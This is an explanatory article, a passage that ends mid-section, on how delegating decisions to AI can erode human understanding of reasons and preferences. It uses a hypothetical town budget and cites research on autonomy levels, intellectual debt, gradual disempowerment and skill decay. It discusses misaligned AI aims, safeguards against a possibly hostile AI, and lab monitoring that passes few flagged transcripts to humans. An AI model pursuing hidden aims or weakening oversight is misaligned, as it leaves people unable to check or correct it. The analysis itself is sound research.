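# Delegating decisions to AI and losing human understanding of the reasons behind them

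## What is handed over when an AI decides, and what can be lost?

Delegating a decision to artificial intelligence (AI) means letting an AI system make a choice, or following its recommendation without weighing it. People now ask AI systems about symptoms, contracts, savings and failing relationships, questions they once took to a doctor, lawyer, adviser or friend. Organisations use AI systems in medical diagnosis and financial trading. How often this amounts to delegation is unclear. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026), in *The social consequences of AI delegation*, caution that most studies so far record what people intend to do or report doing, and few observe what they actually delegate.

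People who delegate a decision to an AI usually benefit right away, by saving time and often by getting a better result. But some argue that each time people hand over a decision, they can also lose some understanding of why decisions come out as they do and of what they themselves want from them, and that these small losses add up. Economists, philosophers and computer scientists have each contributed parts of this argument, which has no single founding text.

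In a hypothetical town, the council divides a fixed transport budget between roads and rail. For decades, planners, councillors and residents settled the split by arguing over it every year. Then the council buys an AI system. In the first year, the system recommends 60 per cent for roads and 40 per cent for rail, and the councillors spend two evenings questioning it. By the third year, they approve its recommendation in a few minutes. By the fifth, the system moves the money itself every quarter. Journeys are shorter, the trains run on time, and the town spends no more than before, but no official can tell residents why the money is divided the way it is.

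Nothing is wrong with the budget in this story, and an audit of its accuracy or fairness might find no problems. *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* (2026) compares such cases with representative government. Citizens hand lawmaking to representatives, and the arrangement stays democratic because courts, journalism, opposition parties and public argument preserve the ability to criticise and replace those representatives. Losing that ability is harmful even if no single law is bad.

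### Degrees of delegation

Over five years the town moves from taking the system's advice, to approving its recommendations, to letting it act alone. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) makes finer distinctions, with five levels defined by the user's role. An operator does the planning and calls on the AI for help. A collaborator shares both the planning and the work with the AI. A consultant gives preferences and feedback while the AI leads. The AI contacts an approver only when it is stuck or needs permission for something consequential. An observer can only read the activity logs and press an emergency off-switch. Feng and colleagues treat the level as a design choice, separate from how capable the system is, so the town could have kept the first year's arrangement with the same software.

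A person's formal role does not determine how much thinking they do. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno define delegation as adopting an AI's recommendation or framing into a consequential decision with little checking, comparison or deliberation, so an AI that formally only advises can end up deciding. Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, points out that a one-word approval can also follow real deliberation, if the reasoning is on record and the approver has read it. The problem arises when people approve something whose grounds nobody could retrieve. The town's third year could be either case, and the minutes of the meeting would not show which.

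Lumbroso gives an example from Virginia's courts, drawn from a 2024 study by the economists Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac. Judges sentencing people for nonviolent felonies saw a ticked box, based on a risk score, that recommended an alternative punishment. The state required written reasons only for sentences outside its guideline range, and it had widened that range to include the recommendation, so judges could follow or ignore the box without explanation. A judge decided every case, yet at the same risk score Black defendants received sentences 12 to 24 per cent longer than those of White defendants, a pattern that became visible only when researchers combined the cases. The study cannot show that requiring reasons would have narrowed the gap, as Lumbroso concedes, but it does show that a human signature on a decision guarantees little about the reasons behind it.

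### Prediction and judgement

The council hands over two things, prediction and judgement. Prediction assigns probabilities to outcomes, and judgement assigns values to their consequences, as the economists Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb explain in *Machine Intelligence and Human Judgment* (2025). Their earlier paper, *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity* (2019), gives a formal version. A decision-maker picks an action *x*, and the payoff *u*(*x*, θ) depends on both that action and a state of the world θ that nobody yet knows for certain. Prediction improves the estimated probabilities of the possible states. The best action is the one with the highest average payoff across those states, weighted by their probabilities. Standard decision theory takes the payoff function *u* as known. In Agrawal and colleagues' account, people come to know it through judgement, which takes time and effort.

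Their example is a bank deciding whether to approve a card payment. A prediction gives the chance that the payment is fraudulent. To act on it, the bank must also know how bad it is to refuse an honest customer and how bad it is to let a fraud through. If, to use invented figures, a wrongful refusal costs 10 dollars in lost goodwill and an approved fraud costs 500, the bank should refuse any payment with more than about a 2 per cent chance of fraud. If a wrongful refusal costs 100 dollars, the threshold rises to about 17 per cent. The bank should therefore refuse a payment with a 5 per cent chance of fraud in the first case and approve it in the second, and it cannot learn which cost is right by improving its fraud detection.

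In the model, a safe action yields *S*. A risky action yields either *R*, which is better than *S*, or *r*, which is worse. Someone who has not yet exercised judgement knows only that, in any given state, the risky action has a probability *v* of yielding *R*. Its expected payoff is therefore *vR* + (1 − *v*)*r* in every state, so even a perfectly accurate forecast of the state doesn't help this person choose. For example, a council that hasn't worked out whether it values fuller trains more than emptier roads gains nothing from knowing exactly how many passengers to expect.

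In 2019 the three economists assumed that only humans could supply judgement, but they have since dropped that assumption. In *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind* (2025) they split judgement into two skills, spotting an opportunity to start or improve something and knowing which action suits a given situation, and they accept that generative AI provides some of both. They also note that full automation requires somebody to specify the judgement in advance. So a town that hands over its whole budget hands over more than forecasts. Either somebody has already decided how many minutes of drivers' time are worth a village's only train, or the system uses a figure that nobody in the town chose. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno warn of the second possibility, because language models carry values from their training and their makers' design decisions, and users who take the output as neutral information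 may adopt those values without noticing.

### Skill, reasons and wants

People who delegate decisions to AI can lose any one of three things and keep the others: the skill to make a decision, knowledge of the reasons for a particular decision, or knowledge of what they want. *Autonomy by Design* (Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez, 2025) distinguishes the first, which it calls skilled competence, from the third, which it describes as the capacity to form values that are really one's own.

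A town can lose the skill to draw up its own transport budget and still understand the reasons behind the one it adopts. In this town, the planners who could model traffic and draw up a budget by hand have retired and nobody has replaced them, so the town would struggle if the system broke down. But each year the officials study a short record of the decision. They can explain that rail gets 40 per cent because the eastern line takes pressure off the town's only bridge, and that the share would fall if the town built another bridge. The council has also debated its priorities and voted on them.

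Even if the planners are still there and have kept their skills, and the council has firm priorities, with people who have no car at the top, they may all lack an account of why the system split this year's budget as it did. The planners could produce a budget of their own, but that would not explain why the system produced a different one. Understanding the reasons for a decision means being able to say why someone or something made it, when it would be wrong and what would change it. Lumbroso bases a standard for records on the last of these. The record of every consequential choice should state the condition under which it would have gone the other way, in a form that an outsider can test. The sentence about the bridge meets this standard, since anyone can ask what the system would recommend with a second bridge in place, but "Rail gets 40 per cent because the system balances many factors"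 does not.

People who delegate a decision can lose track of what they want even if they keep their skills and can explain the system's choices. The planners are skilled, and they know that the system splits the budget to minimise total travel time and would move money to the roads if passenger numbers fell. Someone then asks whether the town would accept slower journeys to keep its villages connected and its centre quiet. The councillors have no view, and know only that the system has always minimised travel time. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (Zhu, Lu and Ding, 2026) describes how people might form such a view, using a hypothetical community that compares energy schemes with forecasts everyone accepts. Its members first favour the highest output, but some may come to care more about preserving land after exploring what each scheme would do to it. The forecasts stay the same while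 the members come to understand their own priorities better. The case is invented, so it doesn't show how often this happens. If it is right, though, a council that stops comparing budgets also loses one way of finding out what it wants.

Some of these losses are more serious than others. Buijsman and colleagues see little harm in a programmer coding less well unaided, so long as programmer and tool together do better than the programmer did alone, and they view the decline of mental arithmetic the same way. They consider losing control over one's decisions and values much more serious. Losing knowledge of reasons falls somewhere between, and how much it matters is disputed. The legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain calls relying on answers that work without knowing why "intellectual debt". Whether a town should mind such debt when the answers are good is a separate question.

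### Opaque systems, misaligned systems and unread explanations

Two better-known worries about AI are easy to confuse with this one. One is opacity, when people cannot tell how a system reaches its outputs. Dowding and Taylor (2024), in *Algorithmic Decision-Making, Agency Costs, and Institution-Based Trust*, follow the sociologist Jenna Burrell in tracing opacity to company secrecy, the public's lack of technical training, or computation on a scale that even the designers cannot follow. The town's ignorance does not depend on any of these. If the system were a ten-line formula on the council's website, officials who never opened the page would know no more than they do now.

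Opacity makes it harder, but not impossible, for people to keep understanding a system's decisions, and they can lose that understanding even without opacity. Mateescu (2026), in *Legitimate Delegation and the Preservation of Human Agency in Trustworthy Agentic AI*, asks only that users can reconstruct what a system did, on whose authority and for which of the goals they gave it, not that they know its internal architecture. This may not always be enough. Buijsman and colleagues argue that an opaque system often gives no sign of when it is failing, so its users cannot tell when to stop relying on it and start asking questions.

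The other worry is misalignment, when a system pursues the wrong aim. Dowding and Taylor mention designs that favour a company's commercial interests over the user's, and biases that nobody intended. A budget system that steered money to toll roads because its vendor owned some would be misaligned, and officials who understood its decisions might well notice. The town's system may still be doing what the council asked for in the first year, but the officials have forgotten what that was. This loss of understanding also makes misalignment harder to detect, because a council with no view of its own has nothing to check the system's aim against.

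Modern systems produce fluent explanations on request, but an explanation does not by itself give anyone understanding, as Zhu and colleagues insist. People first have to read it, and in the experiment behind *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), participants often did not read the explanations in detail. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) describes a prototype whose users welcomed its explanations and looked at them, yet accepted about as much of the advice, with about as much confidence, as they did without them. The researchers attribute this to explanations that were not prominent or concise enough, so better ones might do more. Neither result measures understanding directly. Zhu and colleagues propose a closer test for their energy case, which the town's officials could take in an afternoon. It would ask people to explain the trade-off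 in an option they have not seen before, and to give a fair account of why somebody might choose differently.

### Externalities, preferences and legibility

The councillors who saved two evenings in the third year may not be the ones who face the resident's question in the fifth. Economists call a cost or benefit that falls on people other than the one who chooses an externality. Dowding and Taylor apply the word to algorithms. In their example, a police force relies on historically biased crime data, and the harm falls mainly on the people it polices, who had no say. They distinguish such harms from those that fall on the algorithm's own users. Lost understanding can harm either group, and the difference matters because people have much less reason to consider harm to their successors than harm to themselves.

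A system that divides a budget also needs evidence of what residents want. This commonly comes from stated preferences, which are what people say they want in a survey or at a public meeting, or revealed preferences, which are what their choices suggest they want. The town's residents may say in a survey that they want more rail but still drive to work. Either kind of evidence can mislead, since people can praise trains without having to use them, and a commuter may drive only because the last train leaves at six. Dowding and Taylor note that algorithms usually go by past behaviour, though people also have preferences about their own preferences. A viewer who has mostly watched other things may wish to watch more classic films, but would have to adjust the recommendations deliberately to get them.

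Either kind of preference has to be written down before a government or a machine can use it, and writing it down has its own dangers. The political scientist James C. Scott uses "legibility" to describe how standard names, maps and registers let officials make sense of a place they do not know. In Cato Unbound's *The Trouble with the View from Above* (2010), Scott describes a road in Connecticut that people in Durham call the Guilford Road and people in Guilford call the Durham Road. Both names work well for locals, but they do not work for an ambulance dispatcher because several nearby towns also have a Durham Road, so the state calls it Route 77.

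Scott's warning comes from cases where recording something changed it. France taxed houses by their number of windows and doors, which an assessor could count from the street, and peasants responded by building houses with as few openings as possible, which did lasting harm to their health. In Prussia and Saxony, officials who had come to see forests as timber yields replanted them in straight rows of a single species and age to make the timber easier to measure. Yields held up for nearly a century, but then the soil was depleted, and the trees proved far more vulnerable to disease and storms than the old mixed forest had been. The economist Brad DeLong argued in reply to Scott that a state has to be able to see people in order to protect them.

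What happened to the forest can also happen to preferences. If the town records what its eastern district wants as minutes of travel time saved, it leaves out everything except speed that people there value about their railway, and planners may then rebuild the service around that number. Lumbroso uses "legible" in a different sense from Scott's. In Lumbroso's sense, a decision is legible when whoever made it has written down the reasons in their own words and an equal can judge them. Similarly, preferences are legible when they are recorded so that people, and not only machines, can read, check and dispute them. The travel-time figure would be legible in this sense only if residents could find it, see how officials arrived at it, and challenge it.

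## Why do people and organisations hand over judgement?

The town council bought its budget system to save time and shorten journeys, and the system did both. Nobody on the council chose to stop understanding the budget. The argument that sensible choices like this could add up to a serious loss depends on four premises. The first is that whoever delegates gains at once. The second is that the loss of understanding comes later, is hard to notice and falls partly on other people. The third is that organisations that hold back lose ground to those that don't. The fourth is that a decision gets harder to take back the longer an AI has been making it. Some of these premises are much better supported by evidence than others.

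### The gain comes first

The most detailed figures on how much people delegate come from companies that build AI. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks, complete research tasks for staff without human intervention. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23 per cent in March 2026 to 46 per cent in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 per cent. The mix of tasks changed over those months, so some of the rise may come from researchers choosing better what to delegate, as The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) points out. In October, agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day.

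OpenAI's percentages are success rates, so they don't show what share of all the work people have handed over. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* comes closer to measuring that share. In August 2026 the company's AI, Claude, led about 26 per cent of its AI research and development, up from under 1 per cent in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervised. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, adds that Claude did none of the measured work fully autonomously but at least collaborated with people on more than 90 per cent of it. Claude also researched and assigned these ratings, so they depend partly on an AI's assessment of its own role. Both companies are extreme cases, and a law firm or a town hall probably delegates far less.

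People who delegate heavily to AI seem to value it highly. OpenAI asked 101 people, hypothetically, what share of their team they would give up for three months of access to the best agents, and the median answer was 40 per cent. METR, an independent evaluator, found that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate. It judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration, but had no controlled experiment to confirm this.

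Delegating to AI usually has drawbacks as well as benefits. OpenAI's researchers complained about the agents' research judgement and about "AI slop", which somebody has to sort through. Other people can also benefit from the delegation. If a doctor relies on an AI and the diagnosis is right, the patient benefits most, and the town's residents got the shorter journeys. So people who delegate usually have something to gain immediately, but not necessarily at everyone else's expense.

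### Later costs, and other people's

In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an employee describes what losing understanding can feel like. When everything works, the employee feels that nothing they do matters. When everything breaks, "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore" (quoted by Winsome Marketing). This is one person's remark, but it illustrates why the loss is hard to notice. People find out whether they understand a system when it fails, and good systems rarely fail.

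The volume of work adds to the difficulty. Anthropic's agents made more than a billion decisions in August, according to IT之家. Automated monitoring flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for a closer look, and about 50 of those reach a human reviewer. The monitoring looks for dangerous behaviour, and engineers see the agents' work in other ways too, so these numbers don't measure how well people understand that work. But they show that no group of people could read more than a small fraction of what the agents do.

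Some evidence suggests that people who stop understanding their work will notice, because their results will suffer. Anthropic found that success with its coding agent depended on how well users understood the problem, not on whether they had trained as programmers. That gives people a selfish reason to keep understanding their work. The reason may not be very strong, because experts did only modestly better than people with intermediate knowledge, so someone could lose a good deal of expertise before their results got much worse. A comparison between users also can't show how one person's understanding changes over years of delegating. And in experiments, people often accept wrong answers from an AI without noticing.

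The loss that falls on others is a different problem, because a firm that notices it still has reason to delegate. Imagine ten firms that draw on the same pool of knowledge, made up of experienced staff who move between them, shared methods and habits of checking that newcomers pick up. Each firm that delegates gains 5 but does 8 of damage to the pool, and this damage is split equally among the ten firms. The firm therefore loses only 0.8 from its own decision, so it delegates. When all ten do the same, they gain 50 in total but lose 80, which leaves them 30 worse off.

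| Other firms that delegate | Result for a firm that abstains | Result for a firm that delegates |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4.2 |
| 5 | −4.0 | 0.2 |
| 9 | −7.2 | −3.0 |

A firm does better by 4.2 if it delegates, whatever the others do. Every manager could understand the whole table, foresee the loss of 30, and still be right to delegate. When six firms have delegated, each of them is still ahead by 0.2, while the four that haven't have lost 4.8 each. The delegating firms start to lose too only when a seventh joins them.

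The result depends on the size of the damage. If each firm did 2 of damage instead of 8, all ten would still delegate, and together they would gain 30. If each did more than 50, a firm's own share would exceed its gain and none would delegate. The trap exists only when the damage is between 5 and 50, where it is larger than the gain but each firm's share of it is smaller. With damage of 8, a single firm that owned the whole industry would bear all of it and would not delegate. Nobody has measured where real industries fall in this range. The example covers only one round, but economists have built formal models of how such damage could accumulate.

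### Competition, and the way back

The ten firms in the example end up worse off even though they don't compete with each other. Competition would add to the pressure to delegate. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) predicts that companies that insist on strict human oversight will fall behind those that let AI systems decide. A company can copy an AI system for the cost of the computing, but a human expert takes years to train. Employers must also pay minimum wages and social security contributions for people, and few such rules apply to AI. Competition can also leave the firms even worse off. If part of each firm's gain of 5 comes from customers taken from its rivals, that part disappears once every firm has delegated, and the total gain is less than 50.

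Senior people at AI companies describe being under this kind of pressure themselves. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that, over one weekend in September 2026, OpenAI explained how AI was speeding up the company's research, while its chief scientist called on companies to slow down voluntarily and on governments to make safety rules mandatory. According to The Decoder, Anthropic has said that the world should have the option of slowing or pausing the development of the most advanced AI. It also said that a meaningful slowdown would need verified coordination between companies in several countries, and that no mechanism for this exists. Companies have an interest in presenting their pace as forced on them, so these statements are weak evidence of how much choice they have.

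Much delegation happens where there is little competition. A town council is unlikely to lose residents to a rival town because its budget debate lasts two evenings, and courts, tax offices and most schools are similarly protected. But they face other pressures, including the risk of seeming irresponsible. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist and one of Kulveit's co-authors, told the podcast 80,000 Hours that once machines perform surgery better than people, putting a human surgeon in charge will look as irresponsible as letting a child operate. An official who overrules a system with a good record may face the same reaction. In the surgical case the reaction would be justified, since patients would live who might otherwise have died.

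Competition could also favour understanding. If Anthropic's finding about its coding agent holds more widely, then when two firms use the same AI, the firm whose staff understand the problem will get better results. How long this advantage lasts depends on how much the agents still need from the people who instruct them.

An organisation that has delegated decisions to AI may find it hard to go back. One reason is what Kulveit and colleagues call anticipatory disinvestment, in which firms and individuals stop building up a skill because they expect AI to take it over, even though AI is not yet good enough. A student who expects software to do all traffic modelling within five years will choose another subject. If the software turns out worse than expected, a town that advertises for a planner will find few applicants and will have to rely on the software anyway, partly because students expected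 it to take over the work.

This premise has the least evidence behind it. Kulveit and colleagues offer it as a forecast, and OpenAI's survey about giving up colleagues recorded only what people said they would do. The difficulty of going back also varies a great deal. A town that has kept its records and can borrow a planner from a neighbouring town might rebuild its skills in a few years. If every town in the country has stopped employing planners, there is nobody to borrow and there may be no course to train new ones. How easily a council can go back therefore depends partly on what other councils do, just as each firm's result depends on the other nine firms.

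### From firms to culture and states

Kulveit and colleagues extend the argument from firms to economies, cultures and states. They argue that these systems broadly give people what they want for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, for example by voting or by choosing what to buy. The systems have also needed human work and thought to run, which has given whoever is in charge a reason to keep people healthy, educated and willing to cooperate. In the US economy, consumers account for about 70 per cent of spending, and about 60 per cent of output goes to pay for labour. If AI systems do most of the work and make most of the decisions, both kinds of influence weaken. They argue that people could gradually lose the power to affect outcomes, and eventually even to meet their basic needs, without any AI system rebelling or seizing control.

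In culture, they say, there was a limit on how harmful an idea could become, because a community that took up a sufficiently destructive custom or ideology tended to fail, and the idea disappeared with it. AI systems that write, recommend and talk to each other could keep such ideas going without any human community. Duvenaud gives clickbait as a milder, present-day example. Viewers regret the time they spend on it, and its makers know what they are making, but those who switch to long educational videos lose their audience. Giving every video maker a loyal AI assistant would not change this, because each maker would still be in the position of one of the ten firms.

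Governments need their citizens as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, which gives them influence because they can refuse orders or stop cooperating. Kulveit and colleagues compare a government that lives on taxes from AI companies to a rentier state, which lives on oil or similar revenue and has less reason to answer to its people. Elections might continue while politicians ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to word them and what the existing law is. Kulveit and colleagues write mainly about influence, but here it is closely linked to understanding. Voters can still remove a government whose choices nobody can explain, but they can't tell what to ask the next one to do differently.

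Kulveit and colleagues argue that using one of these systems to make up for losses in another would move the problem elsewhere. For example, if the state taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, people would rely on the state for their living when it no longer depended on them and they had lost their economic influence over it.

The comparison with oil states is suggestive but inconclusive. Norway grew rich on oil and stayed democratic, perhaps because it was a democracy long before it found oil. If so, countries that now have strong institutions may keep them longer than the comparison implies.

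A more basic objection is that institutions do not serve people very well today. The political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page studied 1,779 US policy questions and concluded in 2014 that when most citizens disagreed with economic elites or organised interests, the citizens generally lost. Other researchers dispute that interpretation. Kulveit and colleagues claim only that some mechanisms now keep institutions partly in line with what people want, not that the institutions are just. Duvenaud argues that people's control over their governments is already weak, and that Western states have treated their citizens well for two or three centuries because the states needed them.

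The objection therefore does not disprove the mechanism, but it changes how much people could lose from it. If a town's budget has always favoured the districts with the best-connected councillors, its residents have less to lose by handing it to a machine, and an impartial system might treat them better. But residents who could not correct that budget are unlikely to have more success correcting a machine's.

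Economists expect people to remain employable even if AI is better at everything, because two parties can still gain from trade when one of them is worse at every task. Duvenaud accepts the principle but thinks hiring people could stop being worth the trouble. Similarly, employers don't hire 12-year-olds for a dollar an hour, partly because it is illegal and partly because children would slow everyone else down.

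Duvenaud thinks the best reason for hope is that people will have their own AI advisers, which could warn them about what is happening and help them respond. He sees two obstacles. People can all see a disaster coming and still fail to coordinate, as before the First World War, and governments may not permit AI systems that would help citizens organise against them. He doesn't claim to know whether the advisers will overcome these obstacles. Kulveit and colleagues have no data on how far the process has gone, but they propose ways to measure it, such as tracking the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems.

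### When delegating is rational

Even someone who accepts all of this would sometimes be right to delegate. According to *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025), whether delegating is right depends on how accurate the AI's beliefs are, how closely its aims match those of the person delegating, and its reach, meaning the choices it can get access to.

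The conditions for handing over every possible decision are strict. Even if the AI has exactly the same aims as the person, the person must "totally trust" its beliefs. This means that whenever the person learns that the AI expects any quantity to be at least a certain amount, they expect the same. For example, if a council learns that the AI expects a new station to attract at least 2,000 passengers, the council must expect that too. If the aims might differ, the person must also be sure that they would agree with the AI's ranking of the options after learning exactly what it believes and wants. Herrmann and colleagues think these conditions rarely hold.

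Handing over one kind of decision requires much less, because an AI with somewhat different aims can still be worth using if it is accurate enough to make up for them. Herrmann and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with a box that contains −5, 3 or 8, each equally likely. Alice can open it and take what is inside, or leave it and get nothing. On her own she should always open it, for an average of 2. Bob is told one value that the box doesn't contain before he chooses. If he shared Alice's aims, he would earn her about 2.33 on average. But Bob's own reward is either 4 higher or 3 lower than Alice's, with equal probability, so he sometimes opens boxes that she would want left closed, or leaves good ones closed. Alice averages about 1.92 when Bob chooses, because his different aims lose her slightly more than the third of a point she gains from his better information. She should therefore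 keep the decision.

Access to more options can reverse such a result. In another of their examples, Alice and Bob have the same beliefs and aims, but Alice has access to only three boxes, while Bob has access to those three and two better ones. If each available box is equally likely to come up, Alice averages about 0.67 and Bob 1.9. Alice could pay Bob a fee of 1 each time and still do better than she would alone. Similarly, a council might accept a system whose aims it doesn't fully share if the system can rearrange timetables every night, which no planner could do.

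To make this calculation, people have to know what they want and have some idea of how accurate the AI is and what it aims at. A council that has delegated for years may no longer know enough to do it. Trial and error can help when decisions are small and frequent, but Herrmann and colleagues warn that it becomes a worse guide as the stakes rise.

In *Friend or Foe*, Fudenberg and Liang (2026) consider someone who can't tell whether an AI shares their aims. In their model, a designer must decide which patients to treat. Treating a patient scores 1 if it helps and −1 if it doesn't, and leaving them untreated scores 0. The designer knows how often the treatment helps in each group, such as an age group, but the AI can see more about each patient. It might use this knowledge to find the patients who will benefit, or those who won't. The designer can fix the share of each group that the AI may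 treat and limit how much the AI's data reveal.

They conclude that a cautious designer should rely on the AI only in groups where the treatment helps about half the time. A designer willing to accept a worse outcome if the AI turns out to be hostile can also rely on it in groups with more predictable results.

Some invented figures show why. Suppose a treatment helps 40 per cent of a group. Without the AI, the designer would treat nobody and score 0. Instead, the designer lets the AI treat one patient in seven. The AI's data can identify people who are certain to benefit, but can never show that anyone's chance is below 30 per cent. At best, each treated patient scores 1. At worst, the AI picks people with a 30 per cent chance, who score −0.4 on average. In a group where the treatment helps only 10 per cent, some patients must have a chance of 10 per cent or less. A hostile AI can therefore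 find people who score −0.8 or worse on average, at least twice the earlier loss, while the best possible score is still 1.

The example also shows how Fudenberg and Liang would restrict the data. If a treatment rarely helps, the AI may learn as much as possible about who will benefit, but not about who will be harmed. They would reverse this restriction for a treatment that usually helps.

These safeguards work without anyone knowing the AI's reasons, since an auditor only has to count how many patients in each group received treatment. The town could also cap the share of its budget that the system may move in a quarter. That would protect it from the worst results, but its officials still wouldn't learn why the money moved. Neither paper counts lost understanding as a harm, and each of the ten firms could pass these tests and still contribute to the loss of 30.

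### Human experts and AI systems

People have always left decisions to others who know more. Patients follow medical advice they can't check. Herrmann and colleagues note that patients do this even though doctors spend less time on each case than they would like, and that investors use financial advisers despite disliking the fees. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of a cup of coffee, which takes the work of farmers, agricultural scientists, logistics workers and baristas, none of which the customer needs to understand. On this view, an AI system is one more specialist, and a town that can't explain its transport budget is no worse off than a patient who can't explain a prescription.

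The division of labour is a strong argument against expecting everyone to understand everything, but it still requires that somebody understands each part and that others can check them. When a patient relies on a doctor, the doctor can usually give reasons, a second doctor can disagree with them, and other people can study medicine. The town's residents relied on its planners in the same way for decades. When the planners rely on the AI, there may be nobody left who could answer a resident's question. This can happen without AI, since no single employee understands the whole of a large company or a large piece of software. It can also be avoided with AI, if some people keep learning how the decisions work.

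AI also covers a much wider range of tasks than earlier machines. A calculator does arithmetic, but a person still has to know which sum to do. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI increasingly does both, so people can't simply move to the harder part of the job, as they did after earlier automation. Anthropic compared its models with its researchers at choosing the next step in a research session. Its best model made the better choice 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026, according to gentic.news. Choosing a next step is closer to judgement than to arithmetic, though it is still some way from deciding which problems matter.

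Human experts also differ from one another and live among the people they advise. Doctors make slightly different mistakes, which patients and colleagues can compare, while copies of one AI system are likely to make the same ones. Officials and soldiers can refuse an order they find outrageous, which Kulveit and colleagues regard as one of the oldest checks on governments. AI systems also have advantages. Human experts often can't explain their hunches, and they are expensive and busy. People who could never afford a second opinion can now ask an AI system for one, and it will answer their twentieth question as readily as their first.

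How far people can treat AI as another specialist therefore depends on what record of its reasoning it leaves for others to check. In October 2026 OpenAI released a set of mathematical results from one of its models, with summaries of the reasoning and computer-verifiable versions of many of the proofs. The next day it withdrew three of the manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others, The Rundown AI reports. The error could be found because the argument was written out. The town's system moves money every quarter without leaving a comparable record, and the council has never asked for one.

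## How can small losses of understanding add up?

A town that cannot explain one transport budget may have lost very little, because the budget could still be good and somebody could work out the reasons for it if they turned out to matter. Such losses add up to something serious only if earlier ones make later ones worse or harder to repair. This could happen if unexplained answers pile up like debt. Two mathematical models from 2026 describe other ways it could happen. A person who relies on an AI may practise less and so come to rely on it more, and a society whose members stop learning may deplete the knowledge they share.

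### Intellectual debt

Scientists discovered aspirin in 1897 but could not explain how it works until late in the twentieth century. In *Intellectual Debt*, Zittrain (2022) compares using such a drug to taking out a loan, because people benefit from an answer before anyone can explain it. The loan can be well worth taking when a drug saves lives, and some answers need no theory, such as that peanut butter and banana taste good on a pizza. Researchers may also repay the debt later by finding an explanation, as they did with aspirin, and that explanation gave them new leads on painkillers.

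Using one drug without knowing how it works does little harm. But drugs interact, and if nobody knows how they work, people can find the harmful combinations only by trying them. Ten drugs form 45 pairs, and twenty form 190. If three or more drugs can also interact, twenty drugs form more than a million combinations. Nobody can test that many, so in practice, Zittrain writes, people find the harmful ones after the drugs reach the market.

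Programs can also affect each other. In 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen learned that the cheapest copy of an ordinary book about fly genetics on Amazon cost more than 1.7 million dollars. Two sellers were setting their prices by formula. One charged 99.83 per cent of the other's price, to be slightly cheaper. The other charged about 127 per cent of the first seller's price, probably because it had no copy and would need to buy one from the first seller to fill an order. Each rule made sense by itself, but together they raised the price by about 27 per cent a round. At that rate, a 50-dollar book would pass 1.7 million dollars after 44 rounds.

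Eisen could trace the fault because there were only two rules and both prices were public. Suppose instead that the town's budget system uses passenger forecasts from a ticketing company. A bus firm's software reads the budget and changes the timetable, a navigation app reads the timetable and sends more drivers over the bridge, and traffic counts from the bridge go back into the budget system. One spring the bridge jams every morning. Each operator can show that its own software is working as intended, and nobody is responsible for the loop. Zittrain expects intellectual debt to build up between systems like these, which nobody formally connected.

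A good record can make the problem worse, because when a system is right for years, organisations build it into larger systems, forget about it and stop employing the people who used to make the same judgements. The system still has weak points. Google's image classifier was very accurate on ordinary photographs, yet students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) painted a 3D-printed turtle so that the software classified it as a rifle from every angle. Anyone could spot that mistake, but a town that has let its planners go may have nobody who can spot an equally serious mistake in a budget.

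When Zittrain wrote, an organisation usually had to choose to take on this debt, by buying a system, installing it and deciding what to ask it. O'Sullivan (2026), in *Intellectual Debt After Generative AI*, argues that chatbots have made taking it on routine. They have also made the debt harder to see. A student's essay or an analyst's report used to be evidence that its author understood the subject, because people largely came to understand a subject by writing about it. A fluent report is no longer evidence of that, because a chatbot could have written it. The people who rely on the report can't tell whether its author could defend it, and sometimes the author can't tell either.

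O'Sullivan asks who suffers when people and institutions stop cultivating expertise. *AI Debt* (2026) argues that much of the burden of unchecked AI output falls on the judges, teachers, managers and clients who receive it and have to check, correct or reject it. Someone who saves an hour on a report may add two hours to a colleague's work. If the colleague passes the report on without checking it, that work falls to someone who doesn't know it needs doing.

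Ward Cunningham, the programmer who first described hasty code as "technical debt" in 1992, thought a little of it was healthy. As O'Sullivan explains, the debt was a lack of understanding, which Cunningham's programmers made up for by using the code, learning from it and rewriting it. This works only if people keep learning. Unlike an ordinary loan, which doesn't make the borrower worse at earning money, intellectual debt might make people worse at finding explanations, if relying on answers weakens the skills they would need.

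### Skill and reliance in one person

Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, model this possibility with two equations. The model describes one person who does many similar tasks over a long time, such as a planner who prepares traffic forecasts. The planner's skill, *s*, ranges from 0 to 1, where 1 is the best possible performance. The share of tasks the planner delegates to an AI, *p*, also ranges from 0 to 1. The AI's skill, *a*, is fixed and measured on the same scale as *s*.

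The first equation describes how skill changes:

rate of change of *s* = *s*(1 − *s*) × [(1 − *p*)(1 − *s*) − Δ*ps*]

The square brackets contain a practice term, which raises skill, and a decay term, which lowers it. The practice term, (1 − *p*)(1 − *s*), multiplies the share of tasks that the planner does alone by the room left for improvement, since people with more to learn gain more from their mistakes. The decay term, Δ*ps*, multiplies the share of delegated tasks by the planner's current skill and by Δ, the strength of decay. The factor *s*(1 − *s*) slows all change as skill nears 0 or 1, so skill never leaves that range.

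The second equation describes how delegation changes:

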